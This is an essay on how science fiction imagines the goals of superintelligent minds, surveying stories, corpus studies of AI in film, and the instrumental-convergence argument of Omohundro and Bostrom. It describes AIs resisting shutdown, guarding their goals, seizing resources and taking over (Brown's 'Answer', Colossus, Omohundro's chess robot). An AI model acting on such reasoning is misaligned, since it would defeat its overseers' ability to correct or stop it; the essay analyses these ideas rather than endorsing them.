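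If this reading is right, though, fictional superintelligences save, gather and create because gods traditionally do. The stories' endings would then be evidence about religion, and their writers would have inherited these goals without working out what a superintelligence would want.

Fredric Brown's very short story "Answer" (1954) suggests that religion explains people's reactions to a superintelligent machine better than it explains the machine. Engineers link the computers of ninety-six billion planets and ask the combined machine whether there is a God. It replies that there is one now, and when a man leaps for the switch, lightning kills him and fuses the switch shut. People would no doubt worship the machine, but all it has done is stop someone from turning it off, which would help it achieve almost any final goal.

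The computer in the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) joins its Soviet counterpart, seizes control of the world and tells its designer, Charles Forbin, that he will come to regard it with love. Its goal is the one its builders gave it, even though it sounds like a jealous god. "The object in constructing me was to prevent war," it explains, and it treats humanity's worship as a likely consequence of doing that job.

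### Capital and the future nobody can picture

The god-computers of Cold War fiction also have a political reading. In *Capital as Artificial Intelligence*, Canavan (2015) discusses the *Star Trek* episode "The Apple" (1967), in which a machine named Vaal feeds and protects a small tribe whose members never age. Captain Kirk destroys Vaal and tells the tribe that they will enjoy working for themselves. Canavan reads Vaal as Soviet economic planning as Americans feared it, but points out that it could equally represent the free market, which also shapes people's lives without being accountable to them. The economist Friedrich Hayek considered this a merit because the market combines more knowledge than any single mind could master.

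Steven Shaviro, a cultural theorist, applied a similar idea to *Accelerando* in "The Singularity Is Here" (2009). Michael Froggatt, who reviewed the essay for Strange Horizons, quotes its description of the singularity as "a fantasy of finance capital", in which technology makes everyone rich and nobody has to change society. In Stross's novel the technology arrives, the old rules of ownership stay in force, and humanity falls prey to corporate minds seeking what Shaviro calls "computational surplus value". Surplus value is Marx's term for the value that workers produce beyond their wages and their employer keeps, though Stross's corporations no longer need workers.

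Shaviro means his title seriously. He thinks the singularity has already happened, because flows of capital have escaped human control. Canavan agrees, and calls the novel more "a literalization" of automated capitalism than an allegory of it. In a 2010 blog post that Canavan quotes, Stross similarly compared corporations to alien invaders that do not die, try to grow and avoid pain, and have remade the world for "non-human entities with non-human goals".

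On this reading, a superintelligence expands because it has competitors, and its intelligence only makes it better at competing. Another economic system could give equally capable machines different aims. Canavan finds an example in Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *2312* (2012), where quantum computers can plan the economy of almost the whole solar system in under a second. People first decide what they want through political struggle, and the machines then work out how to supply it. The novel's economic system grew out of the cooperatives of Mondragon, a town in the Basque Country.

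Competition can't explain machines that have no competitors, such as Prime Intellect, which remakes the world in a day. Asimov's "All the Troubles of the World" (1958), which Canavan includes in his history, is even harder to read as an allegory of an economy that exists to grow. Its version of Multivac has carried humanity's troubles for fifty years and secretly arranges its own destruction. When someone finally asks what it wants most, it answers that it wants to die. If one image can represent central planning, the market and a despairing machine, the allegory is much better evidence of how powerless people feel than of what the powerful mind wants.

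Joshua Raulerson's *Singularities* (2013) focuses more on the future that people fail to imagine. It treats the singularity as a "metaphorical construct" that gives shape to the hopes and fears of his time, and reads the novels alongside gadgets, games and the transhumanist movement, which wants to improve people through technology. The opening chapter, *The Punchbowl and the Fishbowl*, begins with the discomfort of science fiction writers, most of whom credit Vinge with an important idea and share his unease about what it does to storytelling. Stross compared the idea to an enormous turd that Vinge had left in the punchbowl. Science fiction had long extended present trends into the future, and Vinge had announced that those trends led to a point where this method stops working.

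Raulerson treats the unknown future beyond the singularity as a reflection of the people imagining it. This reading implies nothing about what superintelligent minds would want, though it may reveal what their admirers want from them. Its weakness is that Vinge also meant his idea as a forecast, with mechanisms and dates. A forecast can express the anxieties of its time and still come true, as many people's fears of war did in the 1930s.

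### Minds without bodies

The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles started *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) from Moravec's prediction that a robot surgeon would read a living brain into a computer layer by layer, destroying the tissue as it went, until the patient woke up inside the machine. She asked how an intelligent person could believe that a mind would come through this unchanged.

Hayles traced the belief to the 1940s and 1950s, when engineers such as Claude Shannon learned to measure information without regard to its meaning or its physical carrier. This simplification was useful to telephone companies, because the same message can travel along a wire or on paper. In her view, people went wrong when they began to think of a person in the same way, as a pattern that happens to be in a body. Information always needs some physical form, and human thought developed in creatures that eat,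 get hurt and die. She didn't object to machines or to changing human nature, but she wanted a posthuman future whose inhabitants would accept that they are physical and mortal.

Hayles discusses *Blood Music*, among other novels, and it suits her question well. A person who lives on as a thousand copies inside Bear's cells no longer has one place, one set of companions or one life to use up, and it's hard to see why they would still want what they wanted before. But the cells are themselves flesh, so for much of the novel bodies have changed form without becoming pure information. The cells leave ordinary matter behind only at the end.

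The futurist Jamais Cascio put the charge more bluntly, telling Maisonneuve that many advocates of the singularity "dislike the body" and the messiness of human relations and politics. He may be right about some of them, but disliking the body doesn't make them wrong about uploading.

A defender of uploading can better answer Hayles by pointing out that a computer is physical too, so even if minds need bodies, it does not follow that they need human ones. If the copy remembers, loves and plans as the original did, the defender can fairly ask what is missing. Anyone who sides with Hayles needs to identify particular desires that depend on having a human body.

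Some of the stories offer possible examples of how human goals depend on the body. Lucy loses pain, fear and desire, then asks a professor what she should do. Samantha in *Her* wishes for a body, later stops wanting one, and leaves. Caroline in *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* still has a perfect body, but nothing can permanently harm it, and she finds her life pointless. Her case suggests that human goals depend more on being vulnerable than on simply having a body.

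This argument gives a different reason to expect goals to drift than Bostrom's worry about copying errors. Even a flawless upload would lose the hunger, tiredness and shortage of time that renewed its wants every day. It would remember caring about dinner and old age but have no new reason to care. The argument makes endings in which the mind leaves humanity more plausible, since it would have less reason to stay, but leaves open what the mind would want next.

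### Minds nobody can describe

The Australian novelist and critic Damien Broderick wrote an early nonfiction book on the singularity, which he called "the Spike". *Terrible Angels* (Broderick, 2012) opens by describing people in this century as "ghosts haunting a futurist dream", who expected gleaming kitchens and electric railways but got wars and financial crises. Broderick suggests that this may be a brief dip in a curve of change that is still rising. If each wave of technology replaces the last ever faster, the future will be opaque because there will be no pattern to reason from.

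According to SF Encyclopedia, one of the most useful ways around this is to centre the story on an untypical character whom today's readers can feel for. Masaki Yamada's *Ada* (1994) has a far-future version of the Victorian mathematician Ada Lovelace, and Paul Melko's *Singularity's Ring* (2008) has five teenagers who function as one person.

As a result, these stories convey little of the singularity's strangeness. The critic in Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Rapture of the Nerds by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow* was surprised at how few stories in a singularity-themed anthology "truly convey at least some of singularity's ultimate estrangement". Stross's "Nightfall", which later became part of *Accelerando*, definitely did. Robert Reed's "Coelacanths" was among the easiest to follow even though humans barely figure in it, so leaving humans out of a story doesn't by itself make the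 minds in it alien.

These techniques bias any conclusion about the goals of superintelligences. An author who needs a sympathetic character will choose a mind with recognisable wants, and will keep minds with stranger aims offstage or have them leave. The superintelligences we get to know best will therefore be the ones least likely to be typical.

*Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* connects the problem with the philosopher Karl Popper, who distinguished technological predictions from prophecies. An engineer who says what will happen if we build a certain bridge is making a technological prediction, while a prophet says where history is going whatever we do. Popper distrusted prophecy partly because history depends on future knowledge, and anyone who could predict that knowledge in detail would already have it. Predictions of the singularity fall between the two, since people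 would have to build the machine but, by Vinge's account, could not foresee the result.

The philosopher David Roden drew the most radical conclusion in *Posthuman Life* (2014): we can learn what posthumans are like only by making some or becoming them. He defined a posthuman as a descendant of human beings or their technology that has broken away from the human world and can survive and act outside it. He called this break "disconnection". His definition deliberately leaves out how such a being would think. Many philosophers hold that any mind must resemble ours in some basic respects, for instance by having beliefs that a patient human interpreter could work out. Roden replied that we don't understand our own experience well enough to know what all experience must be like. For example, people can tell apart two very similar shades of red when they see them together, yet cannot remember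 or describe the difference a moment later.

If Roden is right, every ending in this fiction is a guess, and we can learn nothing about posthuman goals from them. His method is also dangerous, because we couldn't judge whether to create such beings until we had created them, and by then they might be beyond our control. Neither point shows that he is wrong about what we can know.

A stronger philosophical objection is that if nobody can interpret a being at all, nobody has a reason to call it a mind rather than an unfamiliar natural process. To call it a mind, observers have to see it pursuing something. Roden asked only that it can maintain itself and find new uses for the things around it. But even a being that meets this weaker standard needs some energy and material, so it has at least one instrumental goal we can name. We still can't tell how much it needs or what else it does.

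Some predictions remain possible beyond Vinge's wall for a similar reason. A beginner can't predict a chess champion's moves, or she would be a champion too, but she can predict that she will lose because she knows the champion wants to win. Most of the predictions we can still make about a more skilled player depend on knowing the player's goal.

### Fictional AI as a metaphor

Isabella Hermann, a political scientist who studies science fiction, thinks people who search these stories for predictions misunderstand their purpose. In *Artificial Intelligence in Fiction* (2023), she argued that films and novels are dramas for a human audience. Their machines are conscious, rebellious or lovable because a drama needs characters, regardless of what the technology can do, and they mostly serve as metaphors for human life and social conflict. She worried that reading the stories literally draws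 attention away from real harms, such as companies and governments using AI to watch, score and manipulate people. Newer AI agents weaken her contrast between fictional machines and existing technology, but her point about drama doesn't depend on that contrast.

The Kenyon Review's *About the “Singularity”* (2013) puts a similar view more generously. It concedes that science fiction's prophecies are inaccurate, but says they truly represent what their creators and admirers think about human beings and their potential.

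*Her* is a good test for Hermann because its machines behave so oddly at the end. All the operating systems leave, and the film hardly explains where they go or what they will do there. Their departure is baffling as a forecast but easy to understand as a metaphor, in which Theodore's partner has outgrown him and leaves even though she still loves him. The metaphor also explains why Jonze left so much out, since a film about Theodore doesn't need to follow Samantha.

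Sable's ending is hard to read as a metaphor. A critic could connect the boiling oceans with climate change, and the company Galvanic with real companies, and might be partly right. But a metaphor for human greed needs greed that readers can recognise, and Yudkowsky and Soares left Sable's wants almost blank. They did this to make a claim about real minds, and a reader who treats that claim as a figure of speech has not yet agreed or disagreed with it.

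Where Hermann is right, the endings are not evidence about a superintelligence's goals. Roden reaches the same conclusion because he thinks authors cannot know what such minds would want, while Hermann thinks they were mostly writing about something else. A zoologist learns nothing about foxes from Aesop's fox, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. In the same way, Samantha's wish to grow is a human wish.

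Many authors satirize the present and explore a possible future in the same story. In a reply to his critics, Crooked Timber's *Response, Part 2* (2009), Stross called himself "a wildly vacillating agnostic" about whether the singularity will happen, and said he uses it because it is a neat idea to experiment with. His devouring corporations satirize the companies of his day, but the competition that shapes them could also shape real minds, whether or not he expects a singularity.

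## What counts across many works show

A critic can support almost any view of fictional superintelligence by choosing the right story. Six projects have sorted larger collections, from about a hundred works to many thousands, and these help show whether the famous examples are typical. None of the projects set out to study what a superintelligence wants, so readers have to infer that from categories designed for other purposes.

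### Human hopes and machine characters

Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works about AI. They identified four hopes and paired each with a fear:

- People hope for much longer lives, and fear losing their identity.
- They hope for a life free of work, and fear becoming redundant.
- They hope that AI will fulfil their desires, and fear that humans will no longer need each other.
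- They hope for power over others, and fear that the machines will turn against them.

In each pair, control links the hope to the fear. *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* combines the first three pairs in one plot, where the end of death leaves some people barely human, the end of work leaves Caroline without a purpose, and the end of unmet wishes leaves her former nurse needing nobody. But all four pairs concern what people want or fear from a machine. The machine's own goal could be the same in a hopeful story and a frightening one.

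Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, studied the machines as characters. Six critics and a writer from Japan's association of science fiction writers helped them choose 115 fictional AIs. They wanted a spread of dates and media, works with social impact, and originals over imitations. Of these characters, 55 first appeared in Japan and 52 in the United States, and 93 came from novels. Two experts rated the characters on nine features, including friendliness, consciousness, language and ability to learn. Their ratings agreed closely, scoring 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then used a statistical method to group similar characters into four clusters.

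| Cluster | Characters | An example | Average friendliness, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 46 | Astro Boy | 0.84 |
| Buddy | 26 | HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey* | 0.56 |
| Infrastructure | 25 | Skynet in *The Terminator* | 0.82 |
| Machine | 18 | The Robot Mother in "The Mechanical Mice" | 0.58 |

The infrastructure cluster comes closest to superintelligence. Its members have the widest range of abilities and learn the most, and nearly all of them work through networks. They also scored about as high for friendliness as the humanlike robots, which is surprising because the group includes Skynet. However, the differences in friendliness between clusters were small enough to be due to chance.

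Friendliness is a poor guide to a character's goals. Samantha in *Her*, the Joined in *Pluribus* and CelestAI want very different things, but a rater who considered only how they treat the people they talk to might score all three highly.

Osawa and colleagues looked for the main patterns in the ratings and found that characters made up of many units acting together were seen as less human, but no more intelligent, than others. They suggested that people find it difficult to imagine one intelligence composed of many simpler ones. Gilligan's merger story fits this suggestion, since he has the Joined speak through one person at a time.

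### Villains and endings in film

For *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, the newsletter Stat Significant trained a model to find AI characters in more than 24,000 Wikipedia plot summaries and classify them as friend or foe. AI appeared in nearly 15% of mainstream films this decade. It was villainous about half the time, a proportion that has hardly changed in seventy years. The newsletter doesn't report how often a human reader would have agreed with the model, and neither label fits well for a machine that rules people for their own benefit.

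*The Fictional Archetypes of AI* (Peiro, Loup and Aroles, 2025) used fewer films and finer categories. The researchers searched the Internet Movie Database for keywords related to robots and artificial intelligence, found 113 films, and collected 565 pages of synopses. Software then grouped passages that used similar words, and the researchers named the groups.

The largest group, "antagonist", made up 27% of the classified text and included words such as "shoot", "gun" and "door". "Support" made up 22%, and its typical words were "ship", "rebel" and "battle". The other four groups covered relations between humans and AI (17%), missions to save society (14%), systems that dictate behaviour (12%), and governments and other institutions (8%).

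These percentages are shares of text, so they cannot show that AI is the antagonist in 27% of films. Films with longer synopses count for more, and ten of the 113 films belong to the *Star Wars* series. The group names can also mislead. Several of the passages that Peiro and colleagues give as typical of "support" describe space battles in which AI plays almost no part. The method is good at finding similar scenes, but it can detect a motive only if the synopsis describes one in distinctive words.

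Only one of the six projects recorded how the stories end. In *What 100 Years of Movies Say About the Probability of AI Doom*, an article on the website Fictionphile, the hobbyist Boyd sorted 157 films by outcome. People avert a threat from AI in 81 of them, 56 have no doom, and 20 (12.7%) have full doom, meaning that the machines win in some lasting way.

The article itself gives the figure as one in nine, and at one point it gives the sample as 61 films. It also defines a category for threats still going on at the end, but leaves it out of the table of results. Boyd doesn't explain how he found the films. His figures suggest that completed catastrophe is much rarer in AI films than narrow escape, but they are too rough to support anything more exact.

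His categories also group together endings in which the machines have very different goals. Full doom includes *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, a custody ending in which the computer keeps humanity alive under its rule, and *9*, which takes place after machines have devastated the world. *Her* counts as no doom because the operating systems leave. *Blade Runner*, where artificial people with short lives fight for more time, is also classed as no doom.

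Boyd argues that narrow escapes are common because mainstream films need a resolution and total defeat is hard to turn into a franchise. Similar pressure leads authors to have a lone superintelligent hero fall at the end. If Boyd is right, the 81 averted threats reflect what audiences will pay for and are no reason to expect that people could stop a real superintelligence.

### Why fictional machines make bad decisions

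*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) came nearest to counting motives, but its purpose was to test whether AI models that might control robots would make better choices than the robots in fiction. The researchers asked a language model to list works in which an AI or robot makes an ethical or unethical decision. It produced 824 titles, including 95 scientific books. The model then described the decisions from memory and invented alternatives to them.

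Their best-known result is that only 21.2% of the decisions by fictional AIs matched human values. That figure comes from six works, not 824, and one of the six, Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, is nonfiction. Three people judged the possible answers to 51 questions, and the researchers counted only the answers on which all three agreed. The six works also included *The Terminator*, *2001* and Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which robots destroy humanity, so a low score was almost certain.

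The language model also labelled the reasons for bad decisions in 13,058 moments from 783 works. The most common was misinterpretation of directives (14.8%), followed by utilitarian calculation (14.6%), conflicting goals (11.9%) and questionable risk assessment (11.3%). Self-preservation accounted for only 5.1%, and lack of empathy for 0.5%. On these figures, fictional machines mostly do harm while pursuing an aim that somebody gave them or that they think is good.

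These figures are fragile. In *The Terminator*, Skynet attacks because it sees humans as a threat to itself, but the language model described the attack as a logical decision to preserve life on the planet. Sermanet and colleagues noticed this error and considered it harmless, which is fair when the aim is to produce difficult moral questions. But it is serious for a count of motives, because it replaces self-preservation with something like utilitarian calculation. Nobody has checked how many of the other 13,058 moments contain similar errors. Even an accurate label would explain only one decision and would seldom identify a final goal. The label "conflicting goals", for example, doesn't specify the goals.

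The same researchers argued that their results challenge the orthogonality thesis. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the human judges on 79.4% of answers, and on up to 95.8% when given a written set of principles to apply. It also did not treat a request for paperclips as a request to turn the world into them. The researchers concluded that broad intelligence naturally brings common sense, which would make such a disaster unlikely.

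But the thesis allows a machine to understand what people want without wanting it too, and another part of the experiment weakly supports this. When the researchers told the model to reverse its ideas of good and bad, without giving it any principles, its agreement with the judges fell to 23.3%, even though its knowledge of human values had not changed. The support is weak because an instruction is not a final goal.

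### Who and what the counts leave out

Nearly all these counts concern machines. The hope for much longer lives that Cave and Dihal describe comes closest to the transformation of humans. Osawa and colleagues looked for stories in which technology extends human intelligence, and their oldest character is a human cyborg from a 1912 story by Jaroslav Hašek. *Lucy* and *Transcendence* are on the list of 113 films, but nobody coded them separately as stories about people who become superintelligent. Projects that select works because they feature AI will usually miss *Odd John*, *Brain Wave* and *Childhood's End*.

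The film counts also lean towards Hollywood. According to *Imagining AI* (2023), a collection of research on how different cultures picture intelligent machines, Hollywood stories dominate perceptions of AI in the English-speaking West and beyond, although religious, literary and cinematic traditions elsewhere vary greatly. The Japanese study is the exception, since it includes many novels and is split nearly evenly between two countries. The medium matters more here than the language, because a two-hour film has little time to show a mind changing its purpose over billions of years, as the one in *Star Maker* does.

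### The endings of the works read closely

The table below classifies nineteen works from the close readings by the six kinds of ending. It has twenty rows because *AI 2027* has two endings. The last column describes only the final outcome, so *Blood Music* has no expansion label, although the cells rebuild most of the life in North America before they leave. The goal listed is the one the text best supports, even where a character claims another.

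| Work | Year | Who is transformed | Apparent goal | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Man Who Evolved* | 1931 | One man | To satisfy his curiosity | Collapse |
| *Odd John* | 1935 | Nobody, since John and his colonists are born superior | Community and worship | Collapse |
| *Star Maker* | 1937 | The peoples of many galaxies | To awaken further and know its maker | Merger, collapse |
| *Childhood's End* | 1953 | The last generation of children | Unknown, perhaps to join a greater mind | Merger, expansion, departure |
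| *Brain Wave* | 1954 | Every creature with a brain | To explore and be useful | Departure |
| "The Last Question" | 1956 | All of humanity, together with a machine | To answer one question | Merger, creation |
| "Flowers for Algernon" | 1959 | One man | To have friends | Collapse |
| *Blood Music* | 1985 | Most people in North America | To do more thinking | Merger, departure |
| "Understand" | 1991 | Two men | Greco wants to understand, Reynolds to save the world | Collapse for Greco, custody under Reynolds |
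| *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* | 1994, published 2002 | All of humanity, inside a simulation | To keep humans from harm | Collapse |
| The Culture novels | 2000 and 2012 | Whole peoples who Sublime | The Minds look after their society, and the goals of the Sublimed are mostly unknown | Custody, departure |
| *Accelerando* | 2005 | Enhanced people and automated companies | To grow | Expansion |
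| *Friendship is Optimal* | 2012 | Everyone who uploads | To satisfy human values through friendship and ponies | Custody, expansion |
| *Her* | 2013 | Nobody, since only the operating systems change | To learn | Departure |
| *Lucy* | 2014 | One woman | To pass on what she knows | Departure |
| *Transcendence* | 2014 | One man | To heal the planet, as his wife had dreamed | Collapse |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | 2025 | Nobody, since the machines kill everyone | Roughly what training rewarded, including research and approval | Expansion |
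| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | 2025 | Nobody directly | Its makers' goals | Custody |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | 2025 | Nobody, since the machine kills everyone | Wants that nobody chose | Expansion |
| *Pluribus* | 2025, unfinished | Nearly everyone | To join everyone else | Merger so far |

Collapse appears seven times, departure six, merger and expansion five each, custody four, and creation once. These add up to 28, more than the number of stories, because several stories have more than one label.

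This sample was hand-picked for works that are famous or that make a difficulty about goals unusually clear, so it cannot support statistical claims about science fiction. A few of the works are also hard to classify. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the machines take orders from a small group of people, so custody is only the closest fit. The unwritten ninth chapter of *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* would change its ending from collapse to custody. The creatures that resemble tame humans in the race ending of *AI 2027* might count as new life, which would add a second creation ending. Someone else's count could easily put departure ahead of collapse.

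The goals column is harder to change by recoding. Six of the characters seem to want to know, learn or think: Pollard, the cosmic mind in *Star Maker*, Bear's cells, Greco, Samantha and Lucy. None of their six stories ends in expansion, although Greco's might have if he had lived. Four of the five expansion endings date from 2005 or later, and two of those four were written by people who were already warning about AI.

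### Where the counts and the close readings part

Both kinds of evidence suggest that fictional superintelligences seldom do harm out of hatred. Misinterpreted directives were the most common reason in *SciFi-Benchmark*, and Prime Intellect and CelestAI both do terrible things while following well-meant rules. The agreement is weaker than it looks because the language model drew on nonfiction books about AI as well as stories, and some of those books warn about misinterpreted directives.

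Complete disaster is also uncommon. Boyd found it in about one film in eight, even with a definition that includes enslavement. In the table, machines deliberately exterminate humanity in two of the twenty endings, and both endings were meant as warnings.

Boyd's films and the works in the table differ mainly in how superintelligences fail. In more than half of Boyd's films, somebody stops the machine. Collapse is the most common label in the table, but ordinary people play a large part in only three of the seven collapses, those in *Odd John*, *Transcendence* and *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, and in all three the superior mind takes the last step. The causes of the other four are another superintelligence, a flawed treatment, curiosity and the end of the universe's energy. A viewer who knew only Boyd's films would probably expect someone to stop the machine, but most of the characters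 in the table are too capable for that.

The other large difference is departure, which occurs in six of the twenty endings but had no category in any of the six projects. A mind that leaves presumably counts as a friend in a tally of friends and foes, and it counts as an absence of doom in a tally of doom. Neither label records that the most powerful being in the story could have taken the Earth but left.

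## Whether the endings fit the argument for unbounded optimisation

According to a well-known argument, a superintelligence would hardly ever leave the Earth untouched, because it would protect itself, guard its goals and gather resources to achieve its final goal, whatever that was. On this view, the operating systems' quiet exit in *Her* needs far more explaining than the boiling oceans in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

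### From a chess robot to the stars

The American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro worked out much of the argument. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that giving a machine a harmless goal does not make it harmless. The main example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of a ten-minute summary he gave at a conference, is a robot that wants only to play chess. He defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever that goal is and however engineers built the system.

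A chess-playing robot that can rewrite its own software has a reason to do so, because a better algorithm would improve every future game. But a rewrite that slightly changed its goal would spoil those games, so the robot has to study itself carefully and work out exactly what its goal is. If its makers also asked it to play checkers, it has to decide how many games of chess a game of checkers is worth. Economists express such trade-offs as a utility function, which here would assign values to both games. The robot can then choose the action with the highest expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

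Omohundro thought every sufficiently capable system would eventually choose this way, because anything else is wasteful. Suppose you prefer Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. You will keep driving from one to the next, burning fuel only to end up where you started. Competitors punish people and animals for such mistakes only when they notice them. A machine that inspects its own design could look for every possible mistake and remove it before anyone exploited it.

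A chess-playing robot can't play once it is switched off, so it will resist being switched off. It would play less chess if its goal changed, so it will protect that goal. It could also use more computing power, and money for books and tutors. In Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later version of the argument, the robot breaks into computers and robs banks to get them. It also has a reason to spread copies of itself, so that losing one matters less. Omohundro compared the result to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", but the robot bears nobody any ill will. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, found that nearly all careful accounts attribute the danger to a machine's indifference and dismiss the idea of a malevolent machine.

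The step about removing every inconsistency is too strong. Bostrom pointed out that an agent with inconsistent beliefs loses money only if it meets a bookmaker clever enough to exploit them. If it never bets, it may do better to keep the inconsistencies than to spend effort removing them. Even a perfectly consistent agent need not be greedy, because its utility function can level off, so that the hundredth planet adds nothing to the first ninety-nine. Consistency implies only that the agent maximises something, and we still need a reason to think it will never have enough.

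Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would have reason to keep acquiring resources mainly because they would become easier to obtain. He noted that people pile up wealth largely to impress each other, but he thought it a mistake to assume that a superintelligence without rivals would therefore settle for enough hardware to run its own mind. With mature technology, it could turn matter and energy into almost anything, including more thinking time, new lives or defences. It could also build a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that makes copies of itself from whatever it finds. Launching one such probe could be enough to settle a large part of the observable universe.

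He considered a mind that cares only about what happens on its home planet. It would still gain from the stars, because it could use them to calculate better ways of running the planet and to guard it. Impatience would not stop it from spreading either. A mind that cares less about the far future would value a distant planet less, but it would also care less about the effort of collecting it, because that effort lies far in the future too. Growth would end only when the expansion of the universe had carried the remaining galaxies out of reach.

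Bostrom allowed some exceptions. A mind that can't yet travel easily may decide other stars aren't worth reaching, and one that starts late may find them already taken. He also thought other powerful minds complicate the prediction in ways nobody fully understands, which matters for fiction because so many plots involve a rival.

### How much is enough

Whether an agent should risk what it has to get more resources depends heavily on how much the extra resources would further its goal. Suppose an agent holds 10 of the 1,000 units of resources it could reach. It can keep its 10, or it can try for the other 990 with a 0.1% risk of losing everything.

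| What the agent values | Expected value if it keeps 10 | Expected value if it tries for the rest | What it does | The risk at which it would change its mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The number of units it holds | 10 | 999 | Takes them | 99% |
| 1 − e^(−units), which levels off | 0.99995 | 0.999 | Declines | 0.0045%, or about 1 in 22,000 |
| Having done a single task, which it is 99% sure it has done and could check with more resources until it was 99.9% sure | 0.99 | 0.998 | Takes them | 0.9% |

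The first agent would go ahead even with a 98% chance of ruin. The second has a bounded goal whose value can never exceed 1. With 10 units it has nearly reached that limit, and everything else in the universe could add less than 0.00005. It declines because even a slight risk outweighs such a small gain.

But the second agent stops only because of the risk, and it would take the remaining units as well if the risk fell to one in a million. An agent that already had more units would accept less risk. With 20 units, it would refuse any risk greater than about one in 485 million. A superintelligence might be able to make its risks very small, though, and then a bounded goal would restrain it very little.

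The third agent has the most modest goal and still takes everything. The table assumes that if it loses everything, it also fails at its task. Bostrom's example is a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can count them again, then test them, then test the testing equipment. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but if resources are free and the machine has no better use for them, it will keep checking and acquiring more equipment to check with.

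So a modest goal is not enough to make an agent content. The agent may stop taking more because the risk or effort outweighs the small remaining gain. It may also stop looking once it finds a plan that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. Satisficing allows restraint but doesn't guarantee it, because seizing the galaxy may also be a good enough way to secure 32 paperclips. The agent may also want things left alone. The united worlds in *Star Maker* stop moving the stars once they learn that the stars suffer, and they wouldn't start again even if it carried no risk.

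Distance can also limit how much a goal gains from expansion. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, assumed that nearly all goals benefit from more resources, but they made an exception for goals that depend on contact. If knowledge has value only when a whole civilisation shares it, a colony too far away to send messages home is worth little, whereas a happy colony is just as valuable out of contact if the goal is happiness. The minds in Stross's *Accelerando*, which can't bear to lose their connections, have a goal that depends on contact.

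### Minds that stay, and minds that die

The endings in which minds expand fit the prediction, but not always for the reason the argument gives. Stross's minds grow because competition has eliminated those that didn't, and a company can grow that way without a utility function. The new mind in *Childhood's End* needs the Earth's energy only once, so its demand for energy may be bounded.

The custody endings fit the argument surprisingly well. CelestAI in *Friendship is Optimal* looks after people and turns other planets into computers for them, much as Bostrom would expect of a mind that cares about only a few beings. Prime Intellect stores the aliens of four hundred worlds as a defence, because they might one day harm somebody. The Culture's Minds are harder to explain, because they could take far more than they do and don't seem to be held back by fear. The most likely explanation is that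 they usually want other civilisations to run their own lives.

Bostrom suggested that software minds might copy themselves and swap memories until they resembled a "functional soup" more than a society of separate persons. For them, survival would largely mean that somebody kept pursuing the same goal, so two minds that wanted the same thing would lose nothing by merging. Carol in *Pluribus* wants to remain herself and would lose almost everything, so the argument correctly predicts that she will resist and that the Joined will keep trying to convert her.

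Two minds with different goals can also avoid a fight without merging. Bostrom described several reasons an agent would deliberately change its own final goals, including to win trust. It could make keeping its promises a final goal and let others check that it had done so. In a grimmer version from Omohundro's talk, an agent gives itself a real desire for revenge and shows it to possible attackers. Greco and Reynolds in "Understand" know their own minds so well that such a change might have let them trust each other.

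Endings about creating a universe are weaker evidence, because creation could be a means or an end. The computer in "The Last Question" has one task, like the third agent in the table, but it doesn't gather anything to make doubly sure of its answer, and by then there is nothing left to gather.

Some of the deaths also fit the argument. In the argument, survival is an instrumental goal for most minds, so such a mind should give up its life when that serves its final goal better. Will Caster in *Transcendence* and the colonists in *Odd John* may be doing this. Pollard in *The Man Who Evolved* fits only if curiosity was his final goal from the start, because an agent protecting a plan to improve humanity would have stayed out of the chamber after the first change.

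### Leaving, shrinking and waiting

A mind's departure is compatible with the argument if the mind has achieved a bounded goal, can get more of what it wants elsewhere, or has changed its goal along the way. Lucy adopts the aim of passing on what she knows, and may want nothing more once she has done it. Bear's cells in *Blood Music* go where they can do more thinking. Samantha in *Her* seems to want to help at first, but later to want to learn.

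An unbounded optimiser would leave the Earth alone only if it moved to a place where ordinary matter was useless and no rival could follow. If matter were still useful there and collecting a planet took almost no effort, the mind should collect the Earth even if it had found more elsewhere. It would also have a reason not to leave people unsupervised, since they have already made one superintelligence and could make another.

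Writers are free to say that such a place exists, as Bear, Jonze and Banks all do. The minds that go there could be as greedy as any paperclip maximiser and still leave us in peace, because the invented physics lets them pursue their goals elsewhere.

The same freedom helps to explain why none of the six characters who want to know, learn or think expands, even though more resources usually help with learning. Pollard has only one evening. The cosmic mind in *Star Maker* lives in a nearly exhausted universe, and an enemy kills Greco. The cells and Samantha find something better than matter. Lucy is the only one who may simply have had enough, so these six stories are poor evidence against the argument.

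The American futurist John Smart proposed in 2012 that real civilisations do what these characters do. Under his transcension hypothesis, advanced civilisations invariably turn inward, towards smaller, denser and more efficient technology, until they end in something like a black hole and effectively leave the visible universe. He offered this as an answer to the Fermi question of why we see no sign of aliens although the universe has had so much time to produce them. He also thought advanced civilisations would avoid sending us messages or probes, because one-way contact would make younger civilisations more alike and leave less to learn from them.

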